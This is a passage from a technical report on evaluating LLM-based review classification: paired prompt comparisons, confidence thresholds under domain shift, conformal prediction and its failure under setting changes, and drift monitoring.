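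*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends analysing the differences on individual questions instead of comparing two overall scores. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the benefit on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The paired test typically needed less than half the number of questions given by a standard formula for separate samples.

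It can still take a lot of reviews to detect a small difference. Let d be the share of reviews where exactly one prompt is right, and δ the difference in accuracy. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, she needs about

n = 7.85 · (d − δ²) / δ²

In Kotawala's example, one model is right 65% of the time and the other 60%, with a correlation of 0.30 between their results, so d is about 0.33. Detecting this five-point difference takes 1,028 questions. Two versions of a prompt for the same model may differ much less often. If d is 0.10, detecting the same difference takes about 306 reviews. She has to label only the reviews where the prompts' answers differ, perhaps 30 or 40.

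A nonsignificant difference between two prompts doesn't show that they are equally good. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare three prompts for judging whether generated answers were right. Judgments from a prompt about factual correctness agreed much better with human labels than those from a prompt about faithfulness to a source. A third prompt with extra decision steps brought no consistent benefit, but the paper notes that this doesn't show the prompts are exactly equivalent. Comparing every pair among ten prompts takes 45 comparisons, about two of which would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if all ten were equally good.

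### Choosing a threshold for referral

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold. The remaining inputs can go to a person or, as in the systems Nguyen studied, to a larger model. A risk-coverage curve plots the model's error rate on the inputs it answers (risk) against the share of inputs it answers (coverage). Lowering the threshold increases coverage and usually increases risk too.

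The usual method is to choose the threshold on labelled source data. Suppose the analyst will accept an error rate of at most 5%:

| Threshold | Answered, Flipkart | Error rate, Flipkart | Answered, Yelp | Error rate, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 2% | 45% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 4% | 64% | 8% |
| 0.80 | 85% | 6% | 80% | 10% |
| None | 100% | 12% | 100% | 16% |

On Flipkart she would choose 0.90, which gives an error rate of 4%. On Yelp the same threshold gives 8%, and even 0.95 isn't strict enough. She can see the last two columns only if she labels Yelp reviews.

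In an early study of this problem in language processing, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT to answer questions from SQuAD and tested it on an equal mix of SQuAD and another dataset. At a confidence of 0.6, about 80% of its answers to SQuAD questions were right, but only 45% of its answers to the other questions were. A single confidence threshold therefore accepted too many answers to the unfamiliar questions.

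At the confidence threshold that gave 80% accuracy on the mixture, the model answered 48% of the questions. A separate program, trained on SQuAD and a third dataset to predict errors, raised this to 56%. A perfect ranking of the answers would have raised it to 75%. When all the test questions came from one source, the extra program had almost no advantage over plain confidence. This is mildly encouraging for an analyst who classifies Yelp reviews separately, but Kamath and colleagues set their thresholds using the test data. They didn't test whether a threshold chosen on SQuAD kept its error rate on other data.

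Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SHIFT-JEV* with two small Qwen3 models that choose from a numbered list. They calculated confidence from the log-probabilities of the options, as an analyst would for her labels. After fine-tuning the models on four tasks, they used labelled data from those tasks and two others to find the loosest threshold at which they could be 90% confident that the error rate was below 10%. They then applied the thresholds to nine altered or new datasets, with three training runs per model, which made 27 tests. The learned score in the table also uses the gap between the two most probable options and the number of options.

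| Model | Score | Answered | Average error rate | Tests with more than 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Highest probability | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Learned score | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | Highest probability | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Qwen3-4B | Learned score | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |

Every combination exceeded the certified limit on some new data, though those with the larger model or the learned score did so much less often. Without fine-tuning, which is closer to the analyst's situation, the highest-probability threshold for Qwen3-4B never exceeded the limit.

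For some datasets no useful threshold existed. On bank customers' requests and financial tweets, 30% to 60% of the smaller model's answers were wrong even among the 5% it was most confident in. When Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, as when the analyst's labels lacked "neutral", about 65% of the answers still passed the highest-probability thresholds, and all of them were wrong.

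A source threshold can also be too strict. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on MMLU let one model answer only 28.8% of the questions in ARC, another multiple-choice set, compared with 69.5% for a threshold set on ARC. For two other models, the MMLU threshold rejected every ARC question. By contrast, *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) moved thresholds between two sets of long factual texts, and error rates stayed broadly close to their targets.

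So a threshold chosen on Flipkart is only a starting point for Yelp. Certifying one on Yelp takes more labels than the analyst might expect. She found 5 errors in 50 answers above her threshold, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 20%. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculated how many labels certification takes. If the true error rate is 5%, she needs 179 labelled answers above the threshold for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is below 10%. A company that wants the same guarantee for each of 50 product categories needs 450 per category. If the true error rate is 9%, it needs 13,407 per category, because 9% is much harder to distinguish from 10% than 5% is.

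### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction deals with doubtful cases by returning a set of labels instead of a single one. If its assumptions hold, the set contains the correct label at least as often as the user specifies, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. For a target of 90%, the most common version works like this:

1. Take labelled reviews that played no part in writing the prompt, for example 99 of them.
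2. For each one, subtract the probability of the correct label from 1. A high result means that the model gave the correct label little probability.
3. Sort the results and take the 90th smallest. In general, with n reviews and an allowed error rate α, take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new review, include every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than that value.

Suppose the value is 0.70, so the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. If a review's probabilities are 0.62 for "positive", 0.33 for "neutral" and 0.05 for "negative", its set is "positive or neutral".

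The method relies on exchangeability, meaning that the order of the reviews carries no information. If the 99 old reviews and the new one are exchangeable, the new one's result is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This argument no longer applies if the old reviews come from Flipkart and the new one from Yelp.

Even without a shift, the guarantee covers all the sets together, so those with a single label can be wrong more often than the overall rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 sets contain the correct label, including all 300 sets that have several labels. Then only 600 of the 700 single labels are right, or 86%. When Saeed and colleagues let their models answer only if the set had a single option, an average of 24.5% of the smaller model's answers and 12.1% of the larger one's were wrong.

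*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) extends the method to changes in the inputs. Each source review gets a weight:

weight = probability of such a review on the target / its probability on the source

If long reviews make up 20% of the source and 50% of the target, each long review gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.20 = 2.5 and each short one 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. Step 3 uses these weights to find the cut-off. As *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains, this weighting requires the probability of each label for a given input to be the same in the source and the target. As with weighted accuracy estimates, the Flipkart reviews must also include examples of every kind of Yelp review.

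The weights also have to be accurate. Priye and colleagues tested a similar correction for a changed label mix, using a classifier of customer requests. When 30% of requests fitted none of its categories, accuracy on accepted answers fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target. Weights based on the true mix raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. Estimated weights raised accuracy to 86.7%, still below the target. In another test, Priye and colleagues turned some confident right answers into wrong ones without changing the inputs. Weighting by inputs could not correct for this because the inputs were the same, and only new labels helped.

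The guarantee can fail even when the data stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied only the temperature and quantization of eight small models between calibration and use. Quantization stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. The sets were meant to contain the correct label 90% of the time, and the table shows how often they did.

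| Dataset | Same settings | Different settings, average | Different settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

In these tests, the models ran at a temperature of 0.5, while most of the cut-offs came from higher temperatures. This mismatch can exclude correct labels. Suppose the correct label has a probability of 0.20 at temperature 1, the only other label has 0.80, and the cut-off admits labels with a probability of at least 0.10. At temperature 0.5, the correct label's probability falls to about 0.06, so it drops out of the set.

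The size of the effect differed between models and datasets, and some mismatches made the sets too cautious, so the analyst can't work out a standard correction. Doula and Mühlhäuser recommend that researchers state which settings they expect to be used and report how sensitive the results are to changes. If the settings may vary, a user can calculate a cut-off for each and apply the most cautious one. This restored the guarantee in nearly all their tests, but it also made the sets larger. It is simplest for the analyst to keep her settings fixed.

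### Monitoring confidence over time

If she uses the prompt for months, the reviews may change again. Average confidence alone is a poor way to monitor this. For example, the average stays at 0.85 if every review has a confidence of 0.85 one month, and half have 0.99 and half have 0.71 the next. Comparing the whole distributions with a two-sample test is better.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of reviews below each confidence level in the two months and finds the largest difference. A permutation test calculates any chosen measure of difference between the months, then pools the reviews, splits them at random many times, and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

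With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. With 1,000 reviews a month, a gap must be about six percentage points to be significant at the 5% level in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but with 10,000 a gap of two points is enough. She should also decide how large a change has to be before she acts on it.

Repeated tests increase the risk of a false alarm. If nothing changes, running an independent test every week at the 5% level gives a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Dividing the 5% by the 52 tests keeps the yearly risk below 5%, but makes the monitor slower to detect real changes. CUSUM instead adds up deviations from the normal level and triggers an alarm when the sum becomes too large, so it eventually detects a small but lasting drop.

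Saeed and colleagues tested several monitors on sequences of 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 new ones. CUSUM on confidence detected 97% to 98% of complete changes of subject, but it never detected a change in the mix of labels, because the model stayed equally confident. Counting the predicted labels in groups of 50 inputs and comparing them with the usual mix detected 95% to 99% of those label changes. The analyst should therefore monitor both confidence and the share of each predicted label. Neither alarm proves that accuracy has fallen, and they found no drop in accuracy when the label mix changed.

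She also needs to keep labelling a few random reviews, since some failures change neither confidence nor the predicted labels. Small failures take a long time to find this way. When Priye and colleagues turned 2.5% of a classifier's confident, correct answers into errors, a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic and corrected for repeated testing detected the change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes.

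Some alarms are caused by a change in the model rather than in the reviews. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 commercial model services for over four months and recorded the log-probabilities of the next token. The log-probabilities varied even between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests and flagged only large, unusual jumps. They found 37 suspected changes that the providers hadn't announced, 34 of them in open-weight models. The providers they contacted about earlier cases didn't confirm any particular change, though one said it makes changes regularly. The analyst can run a similar check by rescoring the same hundred Flipkart reviews with every new batch.

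Whenever the model, the prompt or the way she calculates confidence changes, she needs a new baseline, threshold and accuracy estimate. Her hand labels remain valid, so she can get all three by running the new version on the same labelled reviews. She can then compare the two versions with McNemar's test. If the reviews have changed but the model and prompt haven't, she should keep the old baseline until she has labelled some of the new reviews. Otherwise she could end up judging later batches against one on which the prompt was failing.
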